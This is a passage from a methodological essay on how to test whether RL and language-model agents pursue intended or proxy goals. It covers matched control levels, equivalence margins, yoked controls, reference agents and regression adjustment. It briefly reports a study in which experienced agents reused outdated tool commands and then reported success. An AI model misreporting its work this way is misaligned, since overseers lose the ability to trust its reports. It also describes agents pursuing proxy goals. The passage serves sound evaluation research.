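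A rotated, reflected or transposed maze has the same junctions, dead ends and number of shortest routes as the original. Swapping start and goal is a weaker match because a dead end beside the start, which the agent can easily enter, ends up beside the goal, where the agent may never pass it. The swap also had the largest effect size on accuracy (0.109), though the difference is well within what chance would produce.

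Two of these transformations are useful in the cheese maze. Transposing a level leaves the top-left corner where it is. If the cheese is there, both path lengths stay the same while most of the input changes, so transposition works as a large sham edit. Reflecting the level from left to right moves the cheese to the top-right corner and preserves its path length and all the structure around its routes. However, the mouse's distance to the top-left corner, the other candidate goal, becomes its old distance to the top-right corner, so the pair is fair only if the mouse is equally far from both upper corners. Neither transformation produces unusual wall patterns, because the generator places each wall independently and is as likely to make a layout as its mirror image.

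### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

Arghal and colleagues conclude from the four transformations that the model's behavior depends on the task and not on incidental properties of particular grids. The p-values alone don't support so strong a claim, because a test can miss a real difference when the data are too noisy. Also, 50 of the 300 grids were fully open, and the model already moved optimally on them every time, so comparing them with their transformed versions could reveal a drop in performance but not an improvement.

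To show that two conditions are the same for practical purposes, the tester has to say first how large a difference would matter. This is the equivalence margin. The tester then computes a 90% confidence interval for the average difference within pairs,

average difference ± 1.645 · s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the two conditions are equivalent within that margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a difference that is too large and one against a difference that is too small.

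Suppose a baseline agent's success rate is 1.5 points higher on the transformed levels, and the differences between paired levels have a standard deviation of 30 points. The 90% confidence interval for the mean difference runs from about −7.5 to 10.5 points with 30 pairs and from about −1.4 to 4.4 points with 300. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case. Only the 300 pairs show equivalence within a margin of 5 points, and neither set shows it within 3 points.

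Smaller margins require many more pairs. If the true difference is zero and the standard deviation is again 30, a tester needs about 310 pairs for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, and about 1,900 pairs for 2 points. Margins are for quantities the tester can only estimate, such as a baseline agent's success rate or a detector's accuracy. Path length needs no statistics, because the tester can require it to be identical in every pair.

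The tester should base the margin on the size of the effect they hope to interpret. If the check limits the difference in difficulty to 5 points, and the tested agent's success falls by 20 points between the control and test levels, at least 15 points of the drop need another explanation. This assumes that the tested agent is no more sensitive to difficulty than the baseline agent. Checking several baselines can make that assumption more plausible.

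### A key with no use

In another set of grids, Arghal and colleagues studied objects that resemble a goal but have no value for the task. In the grid with the locked door, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key.

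They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and does not always suppress that association in favor of the goal in the prompt. The prompt may be a simpler explanation. The published version explains how keys and doors work, including that the model must pick up the key before it can open a door, and appears to be the same for the grids with and without a door. After reading this, a model that sees a key might fetch it as a precaution. A tester could separate the two explanations by rerunning the grid with a prompt that does not mention doors.

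The 75% also needs a baseline, because a good share of random mistakes would bring the agent closer to the key. The 17% is easier to interpret. If the key lay off every shortest route, a model that makes so few mistakes would rarely cross the key's cell by accident.

The grid with two equally short routes and a key on one of them had a fully matched control level, with the same layout and path lengths but no key.

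| | With key | Without key |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Optimal moves | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Went through the key's cell | 67.3% | not reported |

The researchers conclude that the model is biased toward the route with the key, and that this lowers its success. The evidence for the lower success is weak. The paper describes 100 pairs of runs, but its percentages fit 49 or 98 runs, not 100. With 98 runs on each side, the difference in success is four runs, or 4.1 points, with a standard error of 6.3 points. The 90% interval runs from roughly 14 points worse to 6 points better, so the data show neither an effect nor equivalence.

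The 67.3% figure for the route still needs a baseline, which can be calculated from the recorded paths of the control runs without a new experiment. If the model crossed the cell in 50% of control runs, the key raised the rate by 17 points, about two and a half standard errors with 98 runs. If the model already preferred that side and crossed the cell in 60% of control runs, the key added only 7 points, about one standard error. The key may well attract the model, but the published comparison is not enough to establish that.

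The paper also reports that paired runs with and without the key overlapped by 65.6% on average. The measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of cells that both runs visited divided by the number that at least one of them visited. The researchers take the low overlap as evidence that the key changes the model's behavior substantially. Suppose, though, that the model takes the key's route with probability q when the key is there and with probability r when it is not. The two runs in a pair then take the same route with probability

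q · r + (1 − q) · (1 − r)

If r is one half, this comes to one half for every value of q, so the overlap would be the same whether the key had no effect on the model or attracted it every time. If half the pairs coincide completely and the other half share 31% of their cells, the average is 65.6% and the standard deviation 34 points, close to the reported 36. It would help to know the overlap between two runs in the same grid without a key.

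A further control would replace the key with a symbol that has no meaning in games, in the same cell and with its own line in the legend. This would separate the effect of a key from the effect of any object on the route. The same method applies to language-model agents that work with files and tools. In a test of whether an agent goes after a file that looks like a password list, the control would instead contain a file of the same length, in the same place in the directory, with an unremarkable name.

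### Yoked controls and Church's objection

Some features of an episode, such as how long it lasts or when an object scrolls into view, depend on what the agent does, so the tester cannot fix them in advance by editing the level. Psychologists have long used yoked controls for problems of this kind. The method comes from operant conditioning, the study of how the consequences of an animal's actions change its behavior. One animal, the master, controls some event, for example by pressing a lever to end an electric shock. Its yoked partner gets the same event at the same moments, whatever it does. Because both animals receive the same shocks, a difference between them is supposed to show the effect of having control.

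In 1964, R. M. Church argued that random differences between animals can produce such a gap even when control has no effect. *Learned helplessness in chickens* (Job, 1987) describes how later critics applied this argument to learned helplessness, the finding that animals exposed to shocks they cannot escape are later slow to learn to escape. Suppose that half the animals are sensitive to shock and half are not, and that the experimenter pairs them at random. A sensitive master escapes quickly, so both animals in the pair get short shocks, while an insensitive master escapes slowly, so both get long ones. Suppose also that only long shocks to a sensitive animal do lasting harm, and that harmed animals later fail 80% of trials while all others fail 10%.

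| Master | Yoked partner | Shocks | Master later fails | Partner later fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sensitive | sensitive | short | 10% | 10% |
| sensitive | insensitive | short | 10% | 10% |
| insensitive | sensitive | long | 10% | 80% |
| insensitive | insensitive | long | 10% | 10% |

The four kinds of pair are equally common, so masters fail 10% of trials on average and yoked partners 27.5%. The whole gap of 17.5 points comes from random pairing. No master can end up in the harmed group, because any master sensitive enough to suffer also ends the shock sooner. (The percentages are invented for this example.)

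Church also described a bias that arises within a single animal. Sensitivity to shock varies from moment to moment, and a master can end a shock sooner when it is more sensitive. The yoked partner cannot adjust its shocks this way, so it sometimes receives a long shock when it is most sensitive.

### How experimenters replied

Job used chicks one to two days old to test the argument about differences between animals. Each master chick could end a shock by jumping onto a perch, and two chicks yoked to it received the same shocks. A day later, all the chicks had to cross a box to escape or avoid a shock. The yoked chicks failed on 53% of trials, the masters on 21% and chicks without earlier shocks on 3%. Job reasoned that if the pattern of shocks caused the harm, two chicks yoked to the same master should perform similarly, because they had received the same pattern. Their results were practically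 uncorrelated (r = 0.02 for the time taken and −0.03 for the number of failures).

This reply is not decisive, because a non-significant correlation does not rule out a real one, just as a non-significant difference does not show a match. In the two-type example above, the expected correlation between two partners of the same master is one third. After losses, Job had nine such pairs, too few for a correlation below 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. Job's other argument is stronger, because 16 of the 18 yoked chicks showed the effect, and even a generous version of the bias explanation predicts it in only half of them. Job also says that the results do not refute Church's original argument and that the experiment did not test the moment-to-moment version.

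Cormier (1974), in *Bias in Avoidance-Yoked Eyelid Conditioning Comparisons*, supported Church's position. In three experiments with 228 rabbits, the masters could avoid a shock by blinking in time, and the yoked rabbits got a shock whenever their master did. He tried matching the animals before pairing them, yoking several animals to one master, having animals swap roles, and yoking animals to themselves. He concluded that bias caused the difference between the masters and the yoked rabbits in this setup.

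More recent experiments try to address part of the problem through their design. In *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, each of eight mice served as its own yoked partner. Pressing one lever brought food and, on every eighth press, a foot shock. The experimenters recorded the timing of the shocks and replayed them to the same mouse while it had access to a second lever, where the shocks no longer depended on its presses. Differences between mice cannot bias this comparison, but the mouse may be in a different state during the replay. The spinal-learning experiments in *Metaplasticity and behavior* instead matched the animals at testing. The experimenters adjusted the shock for each rat until it produced an equally strong leg movement, and confirmed that the groups did not differ at the start of testing. This rules out the possibility that yoked rats did badly only because they were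 less responsive to the test shock, but it does not address Church's bias, which arises during training.

A yoked control also equates only the variables it copies. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* discusses experiments that reward an animal for varying its sequences of responses, while a yoked partner gets the same rewards whether or not it varies. The partner's rewards are just as intermittent and delayed as the first animal's, but the partner can keep repeating one sequence and still get them, while the first animal stops being rewarded if it repeats a sequence. Losing a reward itself makes behavior more variable, and the yoked condition does not control for that effect.

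### Copying the step budget or the moment an object appears

A tester of AI agents might want to match each control run to its paired test run in two ways in particular. The control run would get exactly as many steps as the test run took, and an object would appear in it at the step when the coin came into view in the test run.

The tester can use one frozen network for both runs, so the runs don't differ in the way a sensitive animal differs from an insensitive one. Variation within a subject remains, because levels differ and many agents choose some of their moves at random. The same network can therefore be quick in one run and slow in the next.

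Suppose an agent has no preference between the test level and the control level and behaves identically in both. Half its runs take 10 steps, and the other half take 40 because it gets lost for a while. The test run has no step limit, so the agent always finishes, but the control run is limited to the number of steps the test run took. In a quarter of pairs, the test run took 10 steps and the control run needs 40, so the control run fails. The agent therefore scores 100% in the test level and 75% in the control, although its goal and skill are the same in both. If run lengths vary so much that two runs almost never tie, the control run is longer in half the pairs, and the agent scores only 50% in the control. The gap arises because the test run sets the limit for both runs, just as the master animal in a yoked shock experiment sets the duration of the shock for both animals.

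Copying the moment of appearance has a similar flaw. Suppose an agent in a scrolling game turns aside to look at any new object half the time, but only if it is on the ground when the object appears. In the test levels, the coin happens to come into view only after the agent has landed on a platform, so the agent turns aside in 50% of runs. In the control runs, a gray rock appears at the copied step. The agent is often in mid-jump at that step and is on the ground in only 60% of runs, so it turns aside in 30%. The 20-point gap looks like a preference for coins, but it comes entirely from how often the agent was on the ground.

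The tester can fix this by setting the budget or schedule independently of the runs being compared and applying it to both levels. The budget can be a multiple of the optimal path length, or the number of steps a goal-agnostic agent took in that level. To schedule when the coin or the rock appears, the tester can draw a step at random before either run begins and use it in both levels, so neither run determines the schedule for the other. In the example with the 10-step and 40-step runs, any common budget gives the agent the same expected score in both levels.

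### Tandem learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers have also used yoking, but to study training rather than to test goals. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) modeled their design on a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein. That experiment coupled two young animals so that both received the same visual input but only one steered, and only the one that steered developed adequate vision. In "tandem" training, an active agent plays a game and learns from its experience. A passive agent with the same architecture learns from the same data in the same order, but acts only when the researchers evaluate it.

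The passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that was enough for the active one, both on 57 Atari games and in several other environments. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, on average across the Atari games. Different starting weights could not fully explain the passive agent's failure. In a "forked" version, the researchers copied a trained agent, froze the original, and kept training the copy on data the original produced. Although the copy started with identical weights, its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

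Ostrovski and colleagues trace the problem mainly to actions that the active agent rarely takes. When the passive agent overestimates the value of such an action, the data contain little to correct it. An active agent that makes the same mistake tries the action, gets a poor result and learns from it. When the active agent took more random actions, the passive agent's performance improved relative to the active one's. This closely parallels Church's argument, because only the active agent's mistakes change the data that both agents learn from.

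These experiments copy training data, while a goal test would copy events within test episodes, but they still bear on how to build a reference agent. It is safer to let the reference agent collect its own data than to train it on recordings of the tested agent. Training on recordings would give the two agents identical experience. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) describes such an arrangement as a controlled form of offline learning, in which the tandem agent differs from the active one only in how the model was initialized. But a reference agent trained this way may do badly simply because it never acted for itself, and a tester could mistake its failures for difficulty in the levels.

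## What to do when difficulty cannot be matched

A matched control level needs a second place for the cheese that is as hard to reach as the first, and some mazes have no such place. In the maze that Mini and colleagues studied, the mouse always starts in the bottom-left corner, and during training the cheese lay near the top right. On an open 13×13 grid, the top-right corner is 24 steps from the start, and no other cell is as far away. Walls can help, because a winding dead end may be more steps away than the corner. They don't help with straight-line distance, because moving the cheese out of the top-right corner always brings it closer to the start on the screen.

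Tasks with several stages are even harder to match. Suppose the mouse has to fetch a key and take it to a door. Moving the key changes both the walk from the start to the key and the walk from the key to the door. If one open cell in ten is the right walking distance from the start, one in ten is the right walking distance from the door, and the two distances are unrelated, only one cell in a hundred meets both conditions. A 13×13 maze with about 120 open cells would then have roughly one suitable cell.

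Some tasks have no path length to compare. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, study language-model agents that use a command line, where many sequences of commands can solve the same task. They point out that an arbitrary change to the environment may leave the agent's strategy unaffected, allow a trivial workaround or make the task unsolvable.

A tester may also lack the means to make a small edit. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard collection of Atari games for reinforcement learning, runs the original game programs in an emulator. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) explain in *JAXtari* that earlier tools for modifying these games could change only what a game keeps in its working memory. In Kangaroo, a tester could stop the monkeys from appearing but could not move the ladders, because their positions are not stored there. Delfosse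 and colleagues rewrote more than 45 games from scratch so that a tester can edit the rules directly, ladders included. But they warn that small differences in implementation prevent an agent trained in one simulator from transferring directly to another, so a tester who wants the finer edits has to train a new agent in the rewritten game.

### Making the edit in the easier direction

If difficulty has to change, the tester can at least make the test easier, so that added difficulty can't explain a drop in success. Suppose a mouse reaches the cheese in 90% of training levels, where the cheese lies 12 steps away. The tester moves the cheese to a cell 4 steps away, and success falls to 50%. A mouse that still pursued the cheese and navigated as well as before should have succeeded at least 90% of the time. The shorter route may have raised success by an unknown amount, so the 40-point drop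 may understate the effect of moving the cheese.

The strongest remedy is to make the edited level easier than the original, so that added difficulty can't explain a drop in how often the agent reaches the goal. This comparison needs no second agent or statistical model. It works only for drops, because a mouse indifferent to cheese also runs into it more often when it is nearby. The edited level has to be easier for a planner and a baseline agent, not only shorter in steps.

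In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents trained on the original versions of 17 Atari games, using several learning algorithms and network architectures, and ran them on simplified versions without further training. The study's project page (Delfosse and Blüml, 2025) gives two examples of tasks the agents failed: crossing a road on which no cars are moving, and catching the ball in Pong when the opponent's paddle is easier to beat.

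Blüml and colleagues describe the drops in score as huge and systematic. They subtract a random agent's score before measuring the change, so if random play earns 20 points, an agent that falls from 100 to 40 has lost 60 of the 80 points it gained by learning. People who played 15 of the games showed no comparable drop. Delfosse and colleagues later tested a wider range of edits with a single learning algorithm, PPO, and again found drops in 15 of their rewritten games. Improvements were rare.

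The human results support the claim that the modified games are no harder, but less strongly than they seem to, because everyone played the modified version last. Practice on the original could have made up for a somewhat harder game. Blüml and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no standardized scale of difficulty. Removing the traffic from a road obviously makes a game easier, but for subtler edits a tester would want to measure the change in difficulty.

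### Easier but unfamiliar

If an agent's score drops in an easier game, difficulty can't be the cause, but the game may still look strange to the agent. The best evidence for this comes from the same study, where some edits to Boxing and River Raid changed only colors, not rules or difficulty. Scores fell about as much as they did after real simplifications, while the scores of agents that worked from a list of objects instead of pixels barely changed. If a new color alone can lower an agent's score that much, a drop of the same size after a simplification is no evidence that the agent pursues something other than the score.

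An edit can also remove a cue that the agent needs to play well. In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent could learn to read the ball's height from the paddle. When the opponent stops following the ball, this agent misses, although it may still be trying to return the ball. Blüml and colleagues conclude that their agents rely on shortcuts. That conclusion fits the evidence, but a shortcut in how an agent perceives the game is different from a proxy goal. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this agent's misses would count as a capability failure.

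Singh and colleagues measured how much unexpected changes to the environment lower language-model agents' success rates. Their software takes a task that a strong model has solved, finds a condition the solution relied on, such as a writable directory, and changes the environment to remove that condition. The instruction and the grading script stay the same. The software keeps a changed task only if the original solution now fails, an adapted one succeeds, and the strong model can still solve the task in some attempts. On one set of 140 task pairs, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. The success rate of GPT-5.5, the best of them on the original tasks, fell from 97.0% to 74.5%.

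Part of that loss comes from added difficulty, because restoring write access takes extra work. To find out how much comes from the agent not knowing about the change, the researchers ran a third version in which the instruction describes the change but doesn't say how to handle it. This recovered a substantial fraction of the loss across models. Someone testing a language-model agent can use the same control by telling the agent that a file has moved and checking how much of the drop remains. Because the message may also draw the agent's attention to the file, the unedited version should include the same message, reworded so that it is true there.

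### Subtracting the change in a reference agent

When no easier edit is available, the tester can run a reference agent on the same two sets of levels. This agent was trained on distinguishing levels, so it should pursue the intended goal. The change in its score between the two sets estimates how much the edit affects an agent that pursues the cheese. The success rates below are invented.

| | Original levels | Edited levels | Change |
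|---|---|---|---|
| Tested agent | 0.92 | 0.41 | −0.51 |
| Reference agent | 0.93 | 0.85 | −0.08 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.43 |

The edit lowered the reference agent's score by 0.08, so the tester attributes 0.08 of the tested agent's drop to difficulty and still has to explain the remaining 0.43. Economists call this calculation difference in differences. It assumes that if the tested agent had pursued the cheese, its score would also have fallen by 0.08, to 0.84.

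Each of the four success rates adds its own sampling error. With 1,000 separate episodes for each, the 0.43 has a standard error of only 0.023. With 100 episodes the standard error is 0.071, and an effect of 0.10 would be too small to detect reliably. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) shows that such a figure can be imprecise even in a large experiment. Its agents operated phone apps, some from an existing benchmark and some new, and their success rate was 14.9 percentage points higher on the benchmark's apps. Adding a list of sub-goals to the instruction widened the gap to 18.8 points. The 95% interval for the 3.9-point increase ran from −4.4 to +13.1, despite 2,285 matched pairs of runs. The published averages imply that only about a fifth of the pairs involved the benchmark's apps, so the success rates on those apps rested on far fewer data than the total suggests.

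Ceiling effects can hide a difference in skill, because two agents can both score close to the maximum even though one is much more skilled. Suppose the reference agent takes 12 steps to reach the cheese and the tested agent wanders for about 60, with a limit of 128. Both almost always succeed. If the edit doubles the distance, the reference agent needs 24 steps and still succeeds, while the tested agent needs about 120 and often runs out of time. Subtracting the reference agent's drop in score from the tested agent's would leave a large drop caused entirely by poor navigation. Step counts or a shorter limit would expose the difference in skill.

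The agents' starting scores also matter. The reference agent's odds of success fell from about 13 to 1 to just under 6 to 1, a reduction of 57%. Applying the same reduction to the tested agent gives an expected score of 0.83, almost the same as the 0.84 from subtraction. But if the tested agent had started at 0.60, subtraction would give 0.52 and the odds reduction would give 0.39. The four success rates are not enough to determine which prediction is right. It is safer to choose a reference agent whose score on the original levels is close to the tested agent's, perhaps by stopping its training earlier.

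Low scores cause the same trouble. On the harder command-line tasks in Singh and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 75.9% to 46.6%, and Mistral-Large-3's fell from 21.1% to 6.9%. GPT-5.4-mini lost about twice as many points, but Mistral-Large-3 lost about two thirds of its successes, compared with 39% for GPT-5.4-mini. Which model coped worse therefore depends on whether the drop is measured in points or as a share of successes, and the researchers interpret each gap alongside the success rates it comes from.

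**Unequal familiarity.** The reference agent has also had more practice with levels like the edited ones. The 0.08 then reflects the added difficulty but hardly any of the effect of unfamiliarity, and the remaining 0.43 includes any effect the unfamiliar level had on the tested agent.

This effect can be large even when the task is easy. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed the software tools that language-model agents use without telling them. Agents with experience of the old tools then failed most tasks, while agents new to the tasks mostly succeeded. The experienced agents copied their earlier commands, even when the tool's description showed the change, and then reported success. A tester who used the newcomers as reference agents would find that the experienced agents did much worse than expected. Habit explains this, and nothing suggests that the experienced agents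 wanted a different outcome. Announcing the change barely helped them, so the disclosure control that worked for Singh and colleagues may fail with agents that have a long history.

There are two partial fixes. The tester can train the reference agent with the cheese only in the right half of the maze and put all the test cheese in the left half, so that the edited levels are somewhat new to it too. The tester can also recolor the walls as a sham edit and measure how much each agent's performance drops. If it drops by 0.10 for the tested agent and 0.02 for the reference agent, then unfamiliarity explains an extra 0.08 of the tested agent's drop, and the unexplained drop shrinks from 0.43 to 0.35. This subtraction assumes that cheese in a new place disturbs the network about as much as walls in a new color, which nobody can know in advance.

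### Letting difficulty vary and adjusting for it

If there is no suitable reference agent either, the tester can let difficulty vary and compare levels of similar difficulty afterward. The simplest way is to group the levels by path length. In this invented example, each set has 1,000 levels, and the edit tends to bring the cheese closer:

| Steps to the cheese | Original levels | Success | Edited levels | Success | Drop |
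|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 200 | 98% | 500 | 88% | 10 points |
| 9–16 | 300 | 90% | 300 | 75% | 15 points |
| 17–24 | 500 | 70% | 200 | 50% | 20 points |
| All | 1,000 | 81.6% | 1,000 | 76.5% | 5.1 points |

The overall drop is only 5.1 points because the edited levels are mostly short, but within each group the drop is two to four times as large. To get a single figure, the tester averages the group drops with fixed weights. Weighting by the original levels gives 16.5 points, and weighting by the edited levels gives 13.5. Both are legitimate but measure slightly different things, so the tester should choose the weights before seeing the results. Narrow groups remove more of the difference in difficulty but contain fewer levels.

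Tasks without a path length need another measure of difficulty. Singh and colleagues sorted their tasks by how often a weak model solved the original version and by how much of that success it lost after the change. The success rate on the original version indicates difficulty reasonably well. The drop also includes the weak model's own trouble with surprises, so adjusting for it could remove some of the effect a goal test is meant to detect.

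Regression does the same job without groups. For an outcome that is either success or failure, the usual choice is logistic regression, which models the odds of success:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b · edited + c · steps

Here p is the probability of success, and "edited" is 1 for an edited level and 0 for an original one. The coefficient c is the effect of distance, and b is the effect of the edit at equal distance. The model uses every level and can include several measures of difficulty at once, but it assumes that the log-odds are linear in distance and that the edit shifts them by the same amount at every distance.

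### Which distances predicted the mouse's choice

The most thorough regression of this kind on a goal-misgeneralizing agent predicted whether the maze network would choose the cheese or the top-right corner. It compares test levels with one another, not with training levels, to find out what affects the choice. After watching the network's runs, Mini and colleagues suspected that three distances mattered, namely those from the decision square to the cheese, from the decision square to the top-right corner, and from the cheese to that corner. An agent that pursued only discounted reward would respond only to path lengths.

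The researchers ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes and kept 5,239, leaving out mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in its training region. They tested 11 measurements, one at a time, as predictors of where the mouse would go. Six did better than always guessing "cheese". All six involved the cheese, and the mouse went to the cheese less often the farther away it was. Distances from the decision square to the corner did not predict the mouse's choice on their own, so the difficulty of reaching the proxy goal seems to have mattered little in these mazes.

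The six predictors overlap heavily. The number of steps from the decision square to the cheese and the straight-line distance between them, for example, had a correlation of 0.886. With this much overlap, a regression can split the predictors' combined effect between them almost arbitrarily. The number of steps from the cheese to the corner had a negative coefficient on its own but a positive one in a regression on all six, as if a longer distance attracted the mouse. The researchers repeated the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept the three predictors whose coefficients never changed sign.

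| Distances used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| Cheese to corner (straight line) | 77.3% |
| Decision square to cheese (steps and straight line) | 75.9% |
| All three of these | 82.4% |
| All three except steps | 81.9% |
| All three except decision square to cheese in a straight line | 81.7% |
| All six | 84.1% |

The best single predictor in this table is the distance from the cheese to the corner, which measures how far the cheese lies from where it was in training rather than difficulty. It still predicts the choice after adjustment for both distances from the decision square. This could reflect a goal tied to a place or the effect of an unfamiliar cheese position, and a tester can't distinguish the two using the regression.

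Dropping the number of steps from the regression lowers accuracy by only half a point, because the straight-line distance stands in for it. The researchers are still confident that steps matter, largely because the network became far less likely to go for the cheese when they edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to it, keeping the straight-line distances fixed. They are less sure that the straight-line distance from the decision square matters. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping it did not lower accuracy. Across 13 networks with different training regions for the cheese, the coefficient for steps was always negative, while the one for this straight-line distance was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one.

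Mini and colleagues used another measure that helps here, although they designed it to test how well they could steer the network. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network assigns to the correct moves along the shortest route. A mouse that makes the right move 95% of the time completes a 4-step route without error 81% of the time and a 40-step route 13% of the time, but its score is 0.95 on both. The measure requires access to the network's probabilities, and it doesn't count detours that still reach the cheese.

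### When edited and unedited levels do not overlap

Adjustment compares original and edited levels of equal difficulty, so the two sets must overlap in difficulty. Suppose the cheese is 2 to 10 steps away in every original level and 20 to 30 steps away in every edited one. Then no original level can be compared with an edited one of the same path length. A regression will still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating the agent's performance to original levels with longer paths, which don't exist.

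Extrapolating success rates from easier levels to harder ones can give very wrong estimates. Suppose the agent succeeds in 98% of original levels at 2 steps and 90% at 10 steps, and in 60% of edited levels at 25 steps. A straight line through the first two points predicts 75% at 25 steps, so the edit seems to lower success by 15 points. A curve that starts flat and steepens can pass through the same two points and predict 32%, so the edit seems to raise success by 28 points. Between 2 and 10 steps, the line and the curve never differ by more than 2 points, so even a few hundred original levels would hardly distinguish them. More data on the edited levels would not help either.

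A version of this problem arises with the maze network. Mini and colleagues left out mazes with the cheese in its training region, partly because the cheese there is probably only a few steps from the decision square. Their regression can therefore describe how the choice varies among test mazes, but it is a poor basis for comparing them with training mazes.

The tester can detect the problem before running the agent by plotting the path lengths of both sets on one chart. If the ranges partly overlap, the tester should compare only levels within the shared range and report how many fall outside it, since the result does not cover those levels. If the ranges don't overlap, the tester can generate original levels with longer routes, for example by starting the mouse farther from the corner, provided training included such starts.

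## Deciding whether a change in behavior reflects the goal

After matching or adjusting, the tester has path lengths, visibility checks, the results of the baseline and reference agents, and a record of what the tested agent did. These help show whether a low score on the intended goal comes from a different goal, lost skill or a side effect of the edit.

### Where the skill survives and where it leads

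Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two extra measurements, each on a batch of 256 levels, to argue that a proxy goal caused their agents' low scores.

A high return on non-distinguishing levels shows that the agent can navigate but not which goal it pursues, because a corner-seeking mouse and a cheese-seeking mouse score alike there. The proxy return on distinguishing levels is the reward the agent would have earned if the designer had rewarded the proxy goal. None of the agents trained on this reward. A high proxy return shows that the agent still has its skill in the changed levels, and shows what it uses that skill to reach. Without this measure, we couldn't rule out that the agent simply gets stuck whenever the cheese is somewhere new.

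In Cheese in the Corner and Cheese on a Dish, every training method gave high returns on non-distinguishing levels, whatever mixture of levels the agents had trained on. The same was true in Keys and Chests, except when agents trained only on distinguishing levels. In all three environments, trends in proxy return mirrored those in intended return, so agents that neglected the intended goal were still competent enough to pursue the proxy.

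Of the three environments, Cheese on a Dish gives the clearest proxy evidence, because touching either object ends the episode and a mouse can earn only one of the two rewards. In Cheese in the Corner, a wall occupies the top-left cell in 25% of distinguishing levels, and in some of the others, walls on both neighboring cells block access to it. A mouse that always heads for the corner can therefore reach it in at most 0.75 × (1 − 0.25²) ≈ 70% of these levels, so a proxy return of 0.65 would be close to the maximum.

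Keys and Chests has no simple proxy reward, so the researchers reported the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. A distinguishing level has only three chests, so a mouse with more than three keys has probably collected too many. But a mouse that picks up every key it passes and has trouble finding the chests would also carry many keys. The return on non-distinguishing levels doesn't rule out this explanation, because those levels have ten chests, which are easier to find than three.

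The two-part check also does not test whether the agent could have reached the intended goal in the changed levels. In a maze this matters little, because walking to the corner takes the same skills as walking to the cheese. But in a platform game such as CoinRun it can matter a great deal, and the tester needs a reference agent to check whether the goal was within reach.

### From measurements to a verdict

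The full procedure has six steps:

1. Remove the levels in which a planner cannot reach every candidate goal within the step limit. Do this before running the tested agent.
2. Run the tested agent on the control levels. If it rarely reaches the goal there, it lacks the basic skill and the test cannot continue.
3. Compare the goal-agnostic baseline and the visibility checks between control and test levels, using a margin fixed in advance.
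4. Run the reference agent on both sets to see what a network of this kind can achieve.
5. Run the tested agent on the test levels and sort the episodes by whether it reached the intended goal first, the proxy goal first or neither.
6. Correct for accidental contact, then look up the pattern in the table below.

The correction in the last step can change the conclusion. Shah and colleagues trained their own CoinRun agents with the coin always at the far end, then tested them over 1,000 episodes with the coin elsewhere. The agents earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, so they had been running into it by accident. Counting every collected coin as a success would have suggested that the agents were pursuing the coin, though they showed no sign of doing so.

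| Intended goal | Proxy goal | Baseline and reference agents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | Not reached | Unchanged | The agent pursues the intended goal in these levels |
| Not reached | Reached | Unchanged | Goal misgeneralization |
| Not reached | Not reached | Unchanged | Capability failure, or a goal nobody listed |
| Not reached | Either | Reference agent drops about as far | Side effect of the edit |
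| Not reached | Reached | Reference agent drops part of the way | Undecided; match the levels more closely |
| Reached | Either | Baseline reaches the intended goal much more often | Undecided; the layout may lead there |
| Reached in some levels | Reached in others | Unchanged | Mixed; report what the choice depends on |

"Reached" means clearly more often than by accident and nearly as often as the reference agent. Many agents fall between those two rates. Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent earns a point for each apple, loses one whenever a monster catches it, and can collect shields that each destroy one monster. They trained some agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always around, and then ran them for 200 steps. These agents often destroyed all the monsters and kept collecting shields they no longer needed.

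Reference agents trained on 200-step episodes collected shields at that stage only about as often as a random agent. The 25-step agents collected more shields and fewer apples than the reference agents, but did not ignore apples. Shah and colleagues place these agents' goal in the middle of a range between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters". The result in such a case is a position on a scale, and reducing it to a yes or no would lose information.

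### One agent, two kinds of failure

The agent that visits colored spheres in a 3D world illustrates the second and third rows of the table. During training, the expert bot sometimes dropped out partway through an episode, so the agent learned to follow it and remember the order of the spheres. The proxy goal is "follow the partner". Shah and colleagues then kept the partner in for the whole episode, replaced the expert with other bots, and ran each pairing 100 times.

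When its input image was flipped, the agent reached neither goal, which makes this a capability failure. Flipping removes no information, so another network could presumably learn the task from flipped images, but this one was never trained on any.

The agent followed the wrong-order bot, which Shah and colleagues call an anti-expert, and scored far worse than a random policy. They say an agent that does nothing or acts at random would usually earn 0 or 1, so a large negative total takes skill. The agent could also observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake.

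Calling this goal misgeneralization is reasonable, but one control is missing. When the partner is misleading, the intended behavior is to leave it and find the order by trial and error. Shah and colleagues list two capabilities for this agent, traversing the environment and imitating another agent, but not exploring alone. Under their definition of capability, a tester would want to check whether a copy of the agent learns to explore after brief training with unreliable partners.

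### Agents and devices

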